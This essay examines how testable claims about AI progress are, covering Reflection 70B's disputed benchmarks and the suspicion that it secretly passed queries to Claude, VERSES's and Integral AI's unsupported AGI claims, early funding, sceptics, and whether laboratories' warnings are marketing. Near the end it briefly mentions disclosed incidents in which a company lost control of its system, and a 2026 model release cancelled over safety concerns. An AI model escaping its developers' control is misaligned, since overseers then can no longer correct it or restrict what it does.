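How long an exaggerated claim lasts depends a lot on what its author releases. Matt Shumer, the head of HyperWrite, a small AI writing company, released almost everything an outsider needed to check his claim. On 5 September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B and called it "the world's top open-source model". He said he had made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using a technique in which the model checks its answer before giving it. According to Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, he also said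 it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested.

Other people could download the model, so they tested it within days. The Decoder (2024) reported that the comparison service Artificial Analysis had found it worse than the ordinary Llama model it was supposedly based on. Shumer said something had gone wrong when he uploaded the files. Five days after the launch, he apologised for getting ahead of himself.

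Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation about a month after the launch. As VentureBeat (2024) reports, he had found a bug in the code that scored the model's answers, and he gave corrected results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
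| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Most of the scores changed only a little, which suggests a careless mistake. But users had noticed that the version Shumer's team offered online sometimes seemed to refer to itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, and they suspected that it was secretly passing their questions to Claude. Chaudhary denied this and released a model that he said showed the same behaviour. One critic replied that a month was long enough to train a new model to do so. Outsiders can test the released files, but they can't check what was running on the team's server at the time.

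The failed launch of Reflection 70B gave little reason to dismiss the idea that models can benefit from checking their own work. A week after Shumer's announcement, OpenAI released its first reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, but it too worked through problems and corrected itself before answering.

The Canadian-listed company VERSES made a much larger claim and released much less. On 19 December 2023, it ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. Wright (2023) covered the advertisement the same day in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. In *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, VERSES said it believed it qualified for this help.

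VERSES based its claim on active inference, a theory associated with its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active inference agent keeps a model of what might be causing its observations, updates the probabilities as new observations come in, and chooses actions that should bring about the situations it prefers or reduce its uncertainty. Doing this exactly soon becomes impractical, because even 30 yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations. VERSES said it had made a breakthrough on this problem, and that its agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning systems while using "orders of magnitude less input data".

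The letter included no results. It quoted Sam Altman as saying that AGI needed another breakthrough, but that is no evidence that VERSES had made one. The company then published a longer, more cautious explanation, *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*. It described much of the work as "still in progress" and said that preliminary results indicated the approach would match or exceed deep learning, whereas the letter had said that it already did. One part of the breakthrough was a proposed technical standard for letting AI systems communicate.

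VERSES promised to publish benchmark results over the following year, so readers at the time had to either trust the company or wait. In 2025, its researchers described AXIOM, a system that learned simple video games from about 10,000 steps of play and outperformed well-known reinforcement learning methods, though on games the researchers had designed themselves. This supports the claim about needing less data on a very small scale, but it falls far short of showing that VERSES was close to AGI in 2023.

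By early February 2026 VERSES had cut its workforce by about half, according to BriefGlance's *VERSES AI Cuts Workforce in Half to Sharpen Focus on Core Markets*. On 10 February VERSES (2026) announced that both founders had resigned for personal reasons. Companies run short of money for many reasons, so these events don't refute active inference, just as a rise in the share price wouldn't have confirmed it.

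Integral AI, a small Tokyo company founded by two former Google researchers, gave outsiders the least evidence to assess. In December 2025 it announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". It set its own three criteria: the system must teach itself new skills without existing data or human help, do so safely, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. In the announcement, the company said that robots had learned new skills in the real world without supervision, but it didn't name the skills or give any scores. TecnoAndroid's *AGI a Tokyo* noted that there were no detailed data or peer-reviewed papers to allow an independent assessment.

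The energy criterion would have been easy to report on. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, the figure ARC Prize uses when comparing human and AI costs, so 100 hours of practice takes about 2 kilowatt-hours. A single high-end AI chip drawing 700 watts uses that much in less than three hours. Meeting the criterion would be a remarkable achievement, and a company that had done so could have reported it by naming one skill and giving two numbers.

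Three months later, Lee's *Ex-Google AI researcher launches robotics startup 'Integral AI' in Tokyo* described a company with 15 employees that had raised about $5.5 million and wanted about $10 million more to scale up its model and prepare it for release. It had worked with the car-parts maker Denso since 2021 on robots that learn from demonstrations. Jad Tarifi, the chief executive, said the next step was a robot that could teach itself to make coffee when told to. That sounds a lot like what the company had already announced in December. The word "capable" may explain the discrepancy, since it could mean that the model has general intelligence or only that it might acquire it one day. The announcement gave no reason to think Tarifi's idea is a good one, though it may be.

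### Large investments before there is a product

Some companies raise large sums without claiming to have built anything yet. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months and another $2 billion in 2025. LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Neither had a product to sell. The funding doesn't prove that experts have examined the approach and believe in it, or that investors have been fooled.

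An investor can sensibly fund an approach to AGI that they think will almost certainly fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor pays $1 billion for a fifth of a company that would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded. The investor's share would then be worth $200 billion, so the investment breaks even on average if the chance of success is one in 200. The company might also make money without reaching AGI, for instance by selling world models to robot makers.

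Investors also back approaches whose supporters contradict each other. They have financed both OpenAI, which scales LLMs, and LeCun, who calls LLMs a dead end. Both investments can make sense as bets, but they can't both be evidence that the funded approach is the right one.

Raising money early isn't a sign of bad faith either. Training large models is very expensive, and the money is needed before there is anything to sell, so a researcher with an honest idea that requires it has to raise funds with only an argument. LeCun has explained his design in public for years, and his investors can read the criticism of it. Sutskever's company has said openly that its first product will be a safe superintelligence. It reveals very little about how it plans to build one, so outsiders can't judge the method, but this doesn't mislead them about what they are being asked to believe.

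According to a report in Fortune (2025), predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power supplies. If people then cite that spending as evidence that AGI is near, they are counting the original prediction twice.

### Successes that stop counting

Dismissive claims can be untestable too. People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that definition, no machine can ever be intelligent, so no result can prove a sceptic wrong.

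Changing one's mind about what a task requires can still be reasonable. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed that a machine could do it by searching through huge numbers of moves. Chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought, so calling Deep Blue an AGI for the sake of consistency would have been silly.

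Whether a test still counts as a measure of general intelligence after a machine passes it depends on how the machine succeeded. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, which was a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. A sceptic who downgrades a test after a system passes it should point to a similar reason, such as leaked answers or a shortcut that won't work elsewhere. Saying that the test "was only pattern matching" isn't enough unless the sceptic can explain what result would have been more than that.

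LeCun's 2022 example of the object on a pushed table shows another way to defend a failed prediction. He could fairly reply that his example was famous by the time chatbots got it right, so it might have been in their training data. But that objection is easy to test by asking about a mug on a tray or a cat asleep on a suitcase, and current models answer such questions well. He could also say that the models still don't understand why the object moves. That may be true, but it is a different claim, and it is compatible with the models answering correctly.

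Sometimes people keep repeating an expert's old claim after the expert has moved on. In 2024 François Chollet said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and LLMs had absorbed everyone's attention. On 3 October 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark and added that, of the LLMs tried on Chollet's benchmark, "none have come close to hitting the mark". A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the benchmark's newest version, even with the less favourable harness.

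The remark about five to ten years is impossible to check, since nobody can observe how the field would have developed without OpenAI. Chollet has been much more careful about his benchmark. In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked him whether an LLM scoring 80% within a year would show that LLMs were on track for AGI. Chollet doubted it would happen but said it might, and that one would have to look at how the model did it. He said training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorization. Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 passed 80% at its most expensive setting.

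He also told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a task that was really new to it. When his foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that a rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within six months. Chollet then reviewed a draft of the foundation's article on Astra, which calls the result meaningful progress. He had therefore just acknowledged the result when TechRadar made him seem more dismissive in October.

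### Sceptics who were right

Sceptics of AI have sometimes been right. People who doubted the US Navy's hopes for the perceptron in 1958 were right about that machine, even though much larger neural networks now do some of what the Navy promised. Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, but those who trained anyway still have jobs.

Self-driving cars are a clear example because people on both sides gave dates. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, many of them about driverless cars, and he has publicly scored them every year since. He expected driverless services to spread much more slowly than the industry was promising, and he was right. Someone who said in 2018 that driverless cars would never carry passengers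 would have sounded similar to Brooks but been wrong, since Waymo's cars now carry passengers every day.

Doubts about scaling have also partly held up. In the 2024 interview, Chollet argued that a model with fixed parameters that simply produced an answer would not cope with unfamiliar puzzles, however large. He thought it would have to adapt while working on the problem. Patel answered that many supporters of scaling agreed but expected this to be easy to add. Developers soon added it in reasoning models such as o3, and it helped, so both sides were partly right.

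Altman had made a similar point in November 2023, in the remark that VERSES used in its advertisement. He said that teaching a model to copy human behaviour and text would not be enough to reach AGI. OpenAI's later models rely heavily on reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so he was right at least that imitation alone could not have taken them this far.

Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra writes such models for itself while playing ARC-AGI-3. He deserves some credit, because many researchers disagreed that these representations would be useful. However, the symbols appeared in notes written by an LLM, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its engineers built in anything symbolic. If they didn't, the result also supports people who said that a large enough neural network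 would learn to use symbols without help. Marcus himself says that we don't know how the system works and that the key question is how robust its ability is.

Most of these successful sceptics had limited their claims by giving a date or naming the machine or training method they had in mind. This made it possible to prove them wrong, so their successes count for more than those of someone who says "never" and hasn't been refuted yet.

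### Whether the laboratories' warnings are marketing

Companies that build AI often warn that it could be extremely dangerous. Many people suspect that these warnings are advertisements, because saying that a product might end civilisation implies that it is very powerful. If that suspicion is right, the warnings shouldn't raise anybody's estimate of how close AGI is.

Some evidence supports the charge. Fortune's report found that many researchers regarded company leaders' talk of imminent superhuman AI as marketing spin. Warnings can also bring a lot of publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it was holding back the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and newspapers around the world covered a model they would otherwise have ignored. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Large companies may also benefit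 if warnings lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Afifi-Sabet reports that critics also accuse the laboratories of advertising when they disclose incidents involving their models. The charge is less convincing here, because a company that admits it lost control of its own system gives customers a reason to leave and risks legal action.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A company that was only pretending to worry would probably have published the warning and sold the model anyway. But it is hard to estimate how much OpenAI gave up, because releasing an unsafe model could have hurt it more, and the cancellation itself drew headlines about how powerful the model must be.

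Some individuals have made more obvious sacrifices. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. He didn't know that OpenAI would later let him keep them. The theory that warnings are marketing doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell give them too.

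The charge of hype can become as hard to test as the claims it targets. A critic can say that a laboratory is promoting its model when it calls the model safe, promoting the model's power when it calls the model dangerous, and promoting its own sense of responsibility when it cancels the model. If the critic would reach the same verdict whatever the laboratory did, the laboratory's actions are not evidence for that verdict.

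A sincere warning can also be useful to a laboratory's marketing department. It can still be mistaken, because laboratory staff base their fears on the same trends and test results as everybody else, along with some unpublished ones. Their sincerity is a reason to ask for the unpublished evidence. Until they show it, their fear adds little to the case that their approach will reach AGI.

The newest warning offers a chance to test the charge. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on how intelligent AI systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI has given up nothing for this proposal so far, and the proposal assumes that the company is on its way to superintelligence. OpenAI would give better evidence of sincerity if it withheld a profitable model that exceeded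 an agreed limit while a competitor sold a similar one.
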